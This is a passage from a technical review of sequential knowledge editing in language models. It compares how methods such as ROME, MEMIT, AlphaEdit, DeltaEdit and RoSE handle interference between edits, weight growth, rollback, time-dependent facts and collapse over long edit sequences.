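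The equation has no term for whether an answer is correct, so strong protection preserves an outdated fact as firmly as a current one. Two compatible facts can also have nearly the same key, because the key comes from the subject's name, often before the model has processed the relation. Edits to the same person's birthplace and employer may therefore interfere with each other. Experiments on repeated edits to one subject test this.

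### How much the keys overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair of 128 facts in eleven models, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B. In every layer of every model, most overlaps were close to zero but a few were large. The overlaps clustered more tightly around zero in larger models and less tightly in later layers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than it has independent directions, so some things have to share directions.

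The overlap between two subjects depends on which one is edited. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, editing a fact about the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would shift the output for the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky by 98% of the requested change, while the reverse edit would cause a shift of 87%. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap is 1.00 both for this pair and for the pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

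Hu and colleagues take these pairs as evidence that models link related knowledge. I think a simpler explanation fits better, at least for GPT-J.

 

The names in each pair end alike, and GPT-J's first layer computes this key from the last token alone. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key in that layer, even if the rest of the names differ. In GPT-2 Large, the keys for "Honda S2000" and "Windows 2000" overlap by 0.41, although one is a car and the other an operating system. These extreme cases overstate the problem because editing methods usually change later layers, where the key reflects more of the name, but smaller overlaps remain in those layers.

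### How small disturbances add up

Hu and colleagues argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, but this holds only if the edits shift the output in similar directions. Suppose 100 later edits each add a shift of length 0.05 to the output for one fact. The total shift has length 5 if they all point the same way, but 0.5 if they are at right angles to one another.

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separates these two factors by writing each update as the product of two vectors. The *activation vector* β determines which keys trigger the edit, and the *influence vector* α is what the edit adds to the output when triggered. For a key k, edit number i adds (k·β) times α. An edit should respond only to its own key, but every edit responds a little to many others. The paper calls the accumulated result *superimposed noise*. For any one fact, this noise depends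 on how strongly other edits respond to the fact's key and how closely their influence vectors align.

In tests on GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit's edits responded to the wrong keys much less than MEMIT's did, which fits AlphaEdit's better results. AlphaEdit still deteriorated as edits accumulated, with success falling sharply once the noise passed a certain level. A threshold makes sense because a shift in a layer's output changes the model's answer only when it makes another answer more probable.

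Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's activation vectors but trains a new influence vector at right angles to the earlier ones when the noise at the new edit's key is unusually high. After 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, the new answer was the most probable one for 93.9% of edits, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit. The published version, *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), reports a matching gain of 16.8%. On ZsRE, a set of questions and answers, the gain was under half a point. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to ZsRE's answers being less alike, which would leave less alignment to remove.

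This kind of separation uses up the available directions. A value in Llama3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 influence vectors can all be at right angles to one another. DeltaEdit therefore stops adding to its list of directions to avoid once they fill three-quarters of the space. By then a new edit may be limited to the remaining quarter, which could in principle make it harder to write. The published scores average over all the edits, so they don't show whether late edits work less well.

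### Three ways of treating past edits

Editors differ in how they take account of earlier edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compare three rules:

- **History-agnostic** editing computes every update as if it were the first. Repeated use of MEMIT works this way.
- **History-regularised** editing adds the keys of all past edits to the matrix A, so that disturbing them carries a penalty. AlphaEdit does this.
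- **Batch-equivalent** editing does the same, but also subtracts whatever earlier edits have already done to the new key's output. After every step, the weights are exactly those that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced.

In the two-edit example, the original weights already gave the second key its requested output of 0, so edit 2 needs no change relative to those weights. The batch-equivalent rule subtracts the 0.8 that edit 1 added to that output. With the first key protected and almost no weight on protecting anything else, this leads to the joint solution, (1, −4/3).

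Liu and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the size of the weights under each rule. They measure size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

| Rule | Ceiling on growth after t edits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | Proportional to t | Updates don't get smaller, and in the worst case they all add up |
| History-regularised | Proportional to 1 + log t | Past keys accumulate in A, so the limit on update number s shrinks as 1/s |
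| Batch-equivalent | Constant | The weights always solve one fitting problem, however many steps led there |

At 10,000 edits, 1 + log t is about 10, so the last two rules differ from each other much less than either differs from the first. These are worst cases, and actual growth can be slower.

The proofs assume that keys and requested changes never exceed a fixed size, and that the keys cover every direction reasonably well. The second assumption is doubtful because 10,000 edit keys can't span the 14,336 dimensions of a LLaMA-3-8B key. It also fails when keys are nearly identical, which is when the joint solution in the example becomes very large. The logarithmic and constant ceilings are therefore better read as long-run descriptions than as guarantees for a particular sequence of edits.

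### The gap between batch and sequential editing

Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, either one at a time or in a batch. With sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the model lost the edits and the ability to classify a sentence's sentiment after about 2,000 edits. Batch editing still worked at 10,000, so the layers could store all the edits. Since the facts and the model were the same, the sequential methods failed because of how the updates were combined.

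The batch-equivalent rule closed most of that gap. With AlphaEdit on LLaMA3, 92.5% of the edits still worked after 10,000 steps. With MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B, success fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, while the MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The norms of the edited layers still grew, by about 25% in the layer that changed most. The rule's main extra memory requirement is a copy of each edited layer's original weights, about 0.2 gigabytes per layer for LLaMA-3-8B.

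Even rounding errors matter over so many steps. Liu and colleagues ran the batch-equivalent rule on Qwen3-8B in three ways that are identical in exact arithmetic. Recomputing the weights from the original ones at each step gave 91.3% success after 10,000 edits, the same as a true batch. Updating both the weights and the inverse of A from their previous versions gave 81.2%, a ten-point drop that looked like forgetting but came only from the buildup of small numerical errors.

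Matching a batch is the right goal only if every past edit is still wanted. Suppose one edit requires an output of 1 for a key, and a later edit requires 0 for the same key. A batch that gives both requests equal weight produces an output near 0.5, which satisfies neither. MEMIT excludes such pairs from a batch for this reason. A developer using the batch-equivalent rule for facts that change over time would need to remove the outdated request from the running totals before adding its replacement.

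Some methods trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, but don't account for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues tested four of these methods on a version of AlphaEdit that also ignores earlier edits. The methods delayed the model's collapse by at most a few hundred edits. Trimming makes each update smaller but doesn't change how the updates accumulate.

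### Linear or exponential growth?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, reach a more alarming conclusion about history-agnostic editing, that the weights can grow exponentially. Their derivation begins with an exact identity. When C is left out, each edit changes the squared norm of the weights by:

(‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖key‖²

The two-edit example follows this rule. Edit 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the squared norm of the weights rises from 0 to 1. Edit 2 lowers an output from 0.8 to 0, so the squared norm falls by 0.64, to 0.36. Edits can therefore shrink the weights as well as enlarge them, and the weights grow only if the new values are larger than the old ones on average.

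Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 and GPT-J, both the old and the new values got larger as the weights grew, and the new ones did so faster. Each edit then enlarges the weights by a roughly constant percentage, so the weights grow exponentially. The identity is a theorem, but the relation between values and weights is a straight line fitted to measurements, so the exponential result holds only as long as that relation does.

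The two papers differ on this assumption. The linear ceiling requires a fixed limit on the size of the requested change, whereas the exponential result lets the new values grow with the weights. An editor that computes its target from the already edited model has no such limit, because a distorted model can require a larger target, which distorts the model further. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse. In their own experiments, for example, the weights of a history-regularised version of MEMIT grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits despite its logarithmic ceiling.

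The results are compatible because the linear ceiling applies while targets stay a normal size and the exponential result applies once they don't. The exponential derivation also covers only the history-agnostic rule, so it doesn't contradict the constant ceiling for batch-equivalent editing, which takes its keys and targets from the original weights.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the feedback directly by rescaling each new target value to the average size it would have in the unedited model, which in theory keeps the weights bounded. With rescaling, MEMIT on Llama 3 collapsed at 1,500 edits instead of 400, and AlphaEdit, which had previously failed at 4,000, completed all 20,877 CounterFact edits without collapsing. Because only the size of the targets changed, this is good evidence that oversized targets help cause the collapse. But MEMIT still failed, so controlling the size of the targets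 isn't enough when nothing protects the earlier edits.

AlphaEdit breaks down after about 2,000 edits in one of these papers and 4,000 in the other. The papers used different versions of Llama 3 and different definitions of success, so neither figure depends on the method alone.

### What the linear theory leaves out

The theory describes the output of one matrix, but the model's answer also depends on all the computation that follows. The same shift in that output can leave an answer unchanged if the model gives it a high probability, yet change it if two answers are almost equally probable.

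MEMIT edits several layers, and changing an early layer alters the keys in later ones, so the keys in the equations don't stay fixed and batch equivalence is no longer guaranteed. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. After 10,000 edits, targets computed on the original model gave 89.7% success on CounterFact, compared with 92.1% for a true batch and 93.8% for targets computed on the current, edited model. The batch is the best solution to the equation but doesn't necessarily give the best edits. The result also suggests that targets from an edited model are safe enough when the update rule keeps the weights under control.

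Edits change the inputs to later layers, which can harm facts whose keys barely overlap with any edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's activations on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts. After 500 ordinary edits, the activations had moved well away from their original range and become more scattered. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, which could explain why a collapsing model loses general abilities along with particular facts.

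The equations also leave out attention, which carries information between tokens. The edited value appears at the subject's name, and attention has to carry it to the position where the model produces the answer. An edit does not work in reverse either, because a question about Seattle's landmarks never produces the key for "Space Needle".

Fine-tuning and most safety patches use gradient training, which changes the weights gradually instead of solving for them in one step. In a linear layer, a single training step on one example follows a similar rule, but without the correction for C. It shifts the output for another key in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. For a whole network, the corresponding quantity is the overlap between the two examples' gradients. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method for continual learning uses this overlap to detect updates that would harm earlier tasks.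 But training takes thousands of steps and changes many layers, so the overlaps change from step to step. A safety patch trained on thousands of conversations also has no single key, so the two-edit formula can't be used to calculate its effect on earlier patches.

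## Experiments that update the same fact or subject more than once

According to the linear theory, a new edit should displace an old one if their keys match and leave it unchanged if their keys don't overlap. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly by applying ROME, MEMIT and related methods to models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### Changing one fact twice

Li and colleagues built an early test, ConflictEdit, from thousands of pairs of related edits. They ran it in 2023 on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Both models were already old, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. In the simplest design, both edits change the same fact. For instance, the first edit might change Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second might change him from Jacques to Maurice.

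They counted how often the newest answer ended up more probable than the one it replaced. They also measured how much of the replaced answer's probability the second edit removed, relative to its level just after the first edit. The table gives both results, plus two for edits that reverse a relation, discussed below. It covers ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn fine-tuning updates into targeted edits.

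| Model and method | Same fact: new answer beats old | Same fact: old answer's probability removed | Reversed relation: old answer's probability removed | Reversed relation: implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuning | 78.9% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT2-XL, MEND | 91.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 99.8% | 96.9% | −0.7% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 83.9% | 32.3% | −1.6% | 2.1% |
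| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-J, MEND | 95.9% | 82.4% | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.8% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.6% | 88.9% | −1.2% | 0% |

After a second edit with ROME, the new answer was almost always more probable than the old one, which lost nearly all of its probability. With MEMIT on GPT2-XL, the new answer was more probable 84% of the time, but the old one lost only about a third of its probability. A developer who checked only which answer was more probable would wrongly think that the old one had gone.

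As a control for proactive interference, Li and colleagues also changed the original answer directly to the newest one in an unedited model. ROME and MEMIT worked about as well after an earlier edit as without one. With an earlier edit, MEND's success dropped from 98% to 91% on GPT2-XL and from 100% to 96% on GPT-J. This could be mild proactive interference. But after an earlier edit, the newest answer has to be more probable than one the editor has just made more likely, which may be harder than overtaking the original answer.

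When conflicting edits are applied together, neither can override the other by being newer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, studied organisations that each edit a private copy of a model and then merge their weight changes. They merged 1,000 pairs of conflicting edits and chose one answer in each pair to keep, but the merged model gave that answer only 37% of the time. When they asked what "fpart" is used for, the model gave high probabilities to both "data migration" and "data transfer". This resembles the compromise that the linear theory predicts for contradictory requests in a batch.

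Adding edits for related facts on the chosen side raised the figure to 77.6%. Zheng and colleagues assume that conflicts between rounds resolve themselves because the later edit overwrites the earlier one. In the ConflictEdit results, the later answer ranks above the earlier one, but the earlier answer does not always disappear.

### Conflicts between facts with different subjects

ConflictEdit also covers the marriage example, in which one edit sets Marie's husband to Jacques and the next sets Jacques's wife to Maurice. The second edit should override the first, but ROME and MEMIT left the probability that Marie's husband is Jacques almost unchanged, so the model kept both contradictory edits. The theory predicts this result because both methods attach the first edit to the key for "Marie" and the second to the key for "Jacques".

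Fine-tuning and MEND removed 60–97% of the outdated answer's probability. Li and colleagues think these methods are better at picking up a reversed relation because they compute their updates from the whole prompt. But no method exceeded 15% on the implicit version of the score for the new fact, and ROME and MEMIT almost always failed. Li and colleagues suggest that these low scores come from a known weakness of language models, which often learn "A is B" without learning "B is A".

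Their third design uses conflicts that depend on a linking fact, as in the *Hamlet* example, where the link is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's. Some methods reduced the contradiction but badly damaged the link. On GPT-J, fine-tuning reduced the probability of the outdated answer by 89% and that of the linking fact by 90%. ROME reduced them by 39% and 81%. A model that no longer connects *Hamlet* with Shakespeare has no contradiction about the play's language only because it has lost a true fact that neither edit was supposed to change.

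### Editing a fact and then editing it back

The obvious way to repair a mistaken edit is to edit the fact back. Li and colleagues tested this on questions with several correct answers, such as which awards a person has won. They changed one correct answer to a wrong one, changed it back, and then checked the other correct answers, which neither edit had targeted.

The edits worked in 78–100% of cases, but 50–97% of the other correct answers became less probable, depending on the model and method. This measure counts any fall, and tiny random changes would lower about half of the probabilities. MEMIT's 50% on GPT2-XL is therefore weak evidence of damage, while the 97% for fine-tuning on GPT-J is strong evidence.

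Li and colleagues largely prevented these losses by training the edit on three correct answers at once. With MEMIT, fewer than 5% of the other correct answers then lost probability. On GPT-J, however, edit success fell from 99.7% to 80.3% in the half of the test where the wrong answer was least like the right ones. The method also requires the developer to know the other correct answers, and it may not protect any that they leave out.

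The formula for a single layer shows why a round trip leaves something behind. Suppose that the layer originally gives the value v₀ for the edited key. The first edit changes this to v₁, which produces the wrong answer, and the second changes it to v₂, which produces the right one again. Both updates multiply a change in value by the same row of numbers, uᵀ, so the total change to the weights is:

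(v₁ − v₀)uᵀ + (v₂ − v₁)uᵀ = (v₂ − v₀)uᵀ

The wrong answer's value cancels out, but the weights return to where they started only if v₂ equals the original value, v₀. The editor optimizes only for a value that makes one particular answer probable, so it need not recover v₀, which also supported the other correct answers.

In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the side effects of editing by how much a model's weights still differed after a fact was edited and then edited back. They applied 1,024 ROME edits to facts that GPT2-XL and GPT-J already knew. The side effects built up steadily and also jumped at a few edits, until the edited layer's weights were hundreds of times their original size. The edits that caused jumps included changing Spain's capital from Madrid to Valencia and the iPhone's maker from Apple to Boeing. Most of these edits had large side effects in both models,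 even when each was the only edit made.

Hu and colleagues found these facts by looking for ones that ROME could change but could restore to the model's original, correct answer less than 10% of the time. In these cases, an ordinary edit came close to blocking a later one. The linear theory rules out blocking within the edited layer, so the cause probably lies in the later layers, which may not be able to use the output of such distorted weights.

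Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to editing the wrong layer. GPT2-XL retrieves these facts in its first five layers, but ROME edits layer 17. Their method chooses a layer for each fact. After 1,024 edits to GPT-J, new edits succeeded 71% of the time with their method, compared with 29% with ROME.

### Subtracting the stored update

A *rollback* undoes an edit by subtracting its weight change, rather than by computing a new update that edits the fact back. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) stores the weight change from every edit and keeps a database of the current facts. When a new fact contradicts one in the database, the system subtracts the old edit's weight change before making the new edit. If no other edit has happened in between, the subtraction restores the earlier weights, apart from rounding error.

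Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when two or three users change the same fact in turn. With ROME on GPT-J, locality was 98% in their tests of single edits, but 4% after two edits to the same fact and 0.6% after three. With ROME on Qwen2-7B, locality fell less, to 64% after two edits and 48% after three. MEMIT kept locality above 99% on Qwen2-7B, but on GPT-J it was 33% after three edits.

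OneEdit, using MEMIT as its editor, kept locality above 98% on both models after three edits. But it gave the newest answer only 83–85% of the time, compared with about 99% for MEMIT alone. Zhang and colleagues say the main limits on the system's performance are gaps in the database and errors in turning users' requests into triples.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rollback, because OneEdit also writes related facts into the model. For example, it edits both directions of any reversible relation, which deals with the marriage problem in ConflictEdit. After three edits, GPT-J answered 86% of reversed questions correctly with OneEdit and 54% with MEMIT.

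Rolling back an edit is less reliable when other edits have followed it. In the two-edit example from the linear theory, edit 1 added (1, 0) to the weights. Edit 2 added (−0.64, −0.48) to bring the second key's output down from 0.8 to the requested 0. Subtracting edit 1 leaves weights of (−0.64, −0.48), so the second key now gives −0.8 instead of 0. The rollback breaks edit 2 because edit 2 was compensating for a side effect of edit 1 that no longer exists. The first key also gives −0.64 instead of its original output of 0.

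This problem doesn't arise if the keys don't overlap or if the developer removes the newest edits first. Otherwise, the developer has to recompute any later edits with overlapping keys. OneEdit's tests of repeated changes to one fact don't show how often this matters in practice.

### Several facts about one subject

Rolling back an edit doesn't help when both edits should stay, such as when one changes the team James plays for and another changes his citizenship. CounterFact rarely tests this case because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* introduces S²RKE, a benchmark that averages 4.9 facts per subject, with 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects.

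A pilot experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits the same but varying how many concerned each subject. Edits became less effective as the number of facts per subject rose from one to two to three, both on the direct question and on paraphrases. Harm to facts outside the edits and to the fluency of the model's text did not increase. In a wider comparison of six methods on three models, only ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, scored much lower when the edits shared a subject. The other methods started with lower scores, which had less room to fall.

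The second edit harms the first because two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, and a single key can retrieve only one value. The similarity between the two keys was close to 1. Batch editing had the same problem, even though it makes all the edits at once.

One value can still serve several facts, as long as it leads to the right team when the rest of the question asks about a team and to the right country when it asks about citizenship. MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 method, therefore trains one value for all the edits to a subject. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that this works well for sentences in the form used for editing but much less well for questions and instructions. They designed RoSE to close this gap. The table shows accuracy on S²RKE with the tests phrased as instructions.

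| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: edited facts | Qwen2.5-7B: paraphrases | Llama 3.1 8B: edited facts | Llama 3.1 8B: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 44.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 44.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 87.3% | 66.9% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, using one shared value raised accuracy on the edited facts from 36% to 75%, so conflicting values account for much of MEMIT's failure on that model. Locality was between 63% and 66% for every method and for the unedited models, so the gains came with little harm to unrelated facts.

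Liu and colleagues explain the remaining errors by comparing two distances on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how far they could shift the trained value in a random direction before accuracy fell below 90%. This distance averaged about 93 for a value that served one fact, but only 23 for a shared value. They also measured how far the layer's output moves when a question replaces the original sentence, which averaged 26. Since this is more than the 23 for shared values, they conclude that rephrasing pushes the model out of the region where the edit works.

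The comparison is suggestive, but it can't be a full explanation. Both figures are averages, and MEMIT-Merge still answered about three-quarters of the instructions correctly. Rephrasing also doesn't necessarily shift the output in a random direction.

RoSE makes two changes. It trains the shared value on several phrasings of each fact, which makes the value more tolerant of shifts. It also leaves out the matrix C, which steers updates away from common directions but magnifies changes in rare ones, including some of the small differences between a statement and a question. Leaving out C reduced the shift from 26 to 17.

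Liu and colleagues argue that C is unnecessary because keys for different subjects barely overlap, with an average similarity of 0.04 in one of their comparisons. That may justify omitting C for edits to one subject, but the argument is weaker for thousands of edits because small overlaps can add up.

RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject at once, so it doesn't solve the problem for edits that arrive months apart. A developer could store every request, roll back a subject's old edits when a new one arrives, and recompute them together with the new one. The RoSE and OneEdit experiments don't test this combination.

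### Facts that change over time

Sometimes the old answer and the new one are both correct, but for different dates. A company's former chief executive, for example, is still the right answer to a question about last year. *RAG or Learning?* tests such cases with real events between January 2024 and October 2025, after the studied models' training data ends. In its list, the world's richest person changes six times, and Larry Ellison holds the title for a single day.

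Before any update, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of the questions about events before 2024 and 11% of those about a single date in the new period. The methods that changed its weights had very different effects:

| Method | Questions about the time before 2024 | Questions about one date in 2024–25 | Questions about several dates in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
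| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| WISE | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% |

With ROME and MEMIT, the model lost many old answers without gaining new ones, which looks more like general damage to factual recall than one version of a fact overriding another. WISE did little harm on average but taught the model almost nothing. Only LoRA fine-tuning added much new knowledge, but the model lost about a quarter of its old answers. Even then, it could almost never answer questions that covered several dates, such as who had been the world's richest person at any point in 2024.

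Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, explain why locate-then-edit methods have trouble with dates. They gave Llama 3 8B the same question with an old date and with a new one, and compared the activations at the last token of the subject's name. In the layers these methods edit, the similarity was at least 0.97. The edit key therefore contains almost no information about the date, so an edit at that point can't store one value for 2023 and another for 2025.

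The unedited model can still distinguish the dates. Huang and colleagues adapted the tracing experiment behind ROME to scramble the date, and found that attention carries the date to the final token separately from the subject and that later layers combine the two. PRISM Edit relies on this when it trains a single value to produce the old answer if the prompt gives an old date, and the new answer if the prompt gives a recent date or none.

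They compared it with other editors on 1,000 real changes, applied in batches of 100. The other methods received the old and new answers as separate edits. METO, an earlier method designed for facts that change, also uses the dates.

| Method | New answer for a recent date | Old answer for an old date | Both correct | New answer when no date is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
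| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

PRISM Edit nearly doubled AlphaEdit's rate of getting both answers right, but it still failed on more than 60% of the facts. The unedited model gave the old answer only 16% of the time, so most of the 61% came from teaching the model the old answers along with the new ones. Developers therefore need a record of both the old and new answers to use this method.

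The balance between the two answers also depends on training. In a smaller test on 100 facts, giving the old answer twice as much weight as the new one raised accuracy for old dates from 67% to 77%. Giving it three times as much weight brought almost no further gain, and accuracy for recent dates fell from 73% to 64%. Without training specifically on undated questions, the model gave the current answer to at most 45% of them.

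### Successive values in the prompt

A developer can avoid changing the weights by putting new facts in the prompt, but old and new answers can interfere there too. *RAG or Learning?* tests retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of dated facts and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. With a basic version, GPT-4o's accuracy on single dates in the new period rose from 15% to 87%, but its accuracy on questions about the time before 2024 fell from 61% to 10%. Its weights hadn't changed, so it still had the old answers, but the retrieved facts kept it from using them.

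The paper's own system, Chronos, also prompts the model to write out its existing knowledge of the period in question, then arranges this and the retrieved facts on a timeline. With Chronos, GPT-4o correctly answered 64% of the older questions and 96% of those about single dates in the new period. When the model was not prompted for its own knowledge, the score on older questions fell to 6%.

In other experiments, the prompt gives every version of a value, one after another, and the model has to recall one of them. Across 39 models, earlier values harmed recall of later ones more than later values harmed recall of earlier ones. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable list-learning tests.

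Edits to the same fact in a model's weights share a key, which favours the newest answer, as the ConflictEdit experiments showed. The weights also contain no ordered list of versions, so a model can't look back through its edits as it can through a prompt. In a prompt, each value has its own place in the text, and the model has to pick the right one. When it picks an earlier value, the later one is still there to be read, so this error doesn't show that early edits to the weights resist later ones.

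Prompts can still help with editing if a developer uses them to produce training examples. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give an edited answer and then retract it. For instance, after an AlphaEdit edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, Llama 3.1 8B's answer placed the tower in Rome and then in Paris. Depending on the editing method, 4–29% of edits to this model failed in this way on direct questions. Adding a second, harder question that mentioned both answers and asked for more about the subject raised the total to as much as 47%.

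To find out whether poor editing methods were to blame, the researchers made unedited models begin their replies with the false fact. Qwen2.5-7B then contradicted itself 95.6% of the time. They take this as proof that inserting an isolated fact is flawed in principle, but an unedited model should correct a false statement, even one it has just made. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often, which suggests that the edits changed more than the first few words of the answer.

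When the prompt included a story explaining why the fact had changed, such as an agreement to dismantle the tower and move it to Rome, the rate for unedited Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. The researchers then trained models to answer without the story as they would have answered with it. In the main comparison, these models contradicted themselves in 4–12% of cases, compared with up to 58% for other methods.

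This gives some support to the prediction that marking a change as a change reduces interference. But the self-contradiction measure counts any return to the old answer as a failure, so it doesn't show whether the model could still say, when asked about the past, that the tower used to be in Paris.

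## Benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of edits in sequence

Long editing benchmarks change hundreds or thousands of different facts in one model and rarely edit facts about the same subject twice. Nearly all the edits are compatible with one another, so these benchmarks mostly test collateral interference.

### What the benchmarks measure, and when

Most studies use one of two datasets, CounterFact or zsRE. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements, which an editing method adds to the model through unfinished sentences such as "Porto is a twin city of". Its efficacy score is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. zsRE contains questions with true answers, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", and its score is the share of questions for which the right answer is the model's most probable answer.

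A broken model scores about zero on zsRE but about 50% on CounterFact, which compares the probabilities of two answers. When both are unlikely, chance decides which one ranks higher. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. The model then scored 50.5% on CounterFact and 0.05% on zsRE. Before editing, it scored 7.0% on CounterFact and 35.7% on zsRE, so the damage looks like an improvement on CounterFact.

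The scoring rule also affects results for models that still work. After 3,000 AlphaEdit edits to the same model, Zhang and colleagues found that the new CounterFact answer was more probable than the old one 93.8% of the time. Cao and colleagues had reported 77.1% for the same method and number of edits, but they required the new answer to be the most probable of all.

The timing of the tests can matter even more. Researchers can test each edit just after making it, but they have to test all the edits at the end to see whether the model retained them. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) did both in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. When they fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on one fact at a time, nearly every edit worked at first, but the model kept only a handful of earlier edits at any point.

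A score measured at the end of a sequence of edits combines edits that worked but were later lost with edits that never worked. The reliability score in *QueueEDIT* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has this limitation because it averages accuracy over all the edits made so far.

### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

Gupta and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe in detail how a long sequence of edits fails. They applied ROME to four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice. At first almost every new edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier ones and became less accurate about similar subjects. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost most of the earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited.

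MEMIT followed the same course more slowly. The sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits when they were made to GPT-J one at a time. Before then, GPT-J forgot only about a third as many edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

In the first phase, new edits work and old ones fade, as the linear theory predicts for keys that overlap slightly. In the second phase, the model fails at everything, so the loss of an old edit is no longer much evidence of which later edit disturbed it.

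Gupta and colleagues also found that single edits triggered ROME's collapse. These *disabling edits* moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did, and they broke the model even when applied to an unedited copy. With MEMIT, the last edit before the collapse did not break an unedited copy, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits.

### A fault in ROME's code

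ROME's sudden collapse turned out to come from its code. The method computes its edit key as an average over several prompts that begin with random text. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that the published code used this average key, k, in some parts of the formula and the key from the plain prompt, k°, in others. The code therefore computed:

Update = (v − Wk°) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

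The denominator is always positive if the same key is used throughout, but two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

Using the average key everywhere solved the problem. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with r-ROME, the repaired version. In *WilKE*, Hu and colleagues saw that a few ROME edits caused jumps in damage, and they blamed the choice of layer. Gupta and colleagues identify those jumps as the same problem, which casts doubt on part of the evidence in *WilKE*.

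The repair did not stop the gradual damage, although an efficacy score of 98% does not show it. The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.8 percentage points when the researchers made each of the 5,000 edits separately, but by only 72.1 points after they made them in sequence. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer's lead over the edited one fell from 26.0 points to 0.2.

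### Protecting the strongest directions

With the coding fault out of the way, researchers still had to explain why long sequences of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits ruin a model. Zhang and colleagues looked for an answer in the structure of the edited weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u, with strength σ. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest parts supplied only 5% of the total strength but were enough to recover about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did much more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

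The researchers then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held up for about ten rounds but had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the strongest directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees from their original positions.

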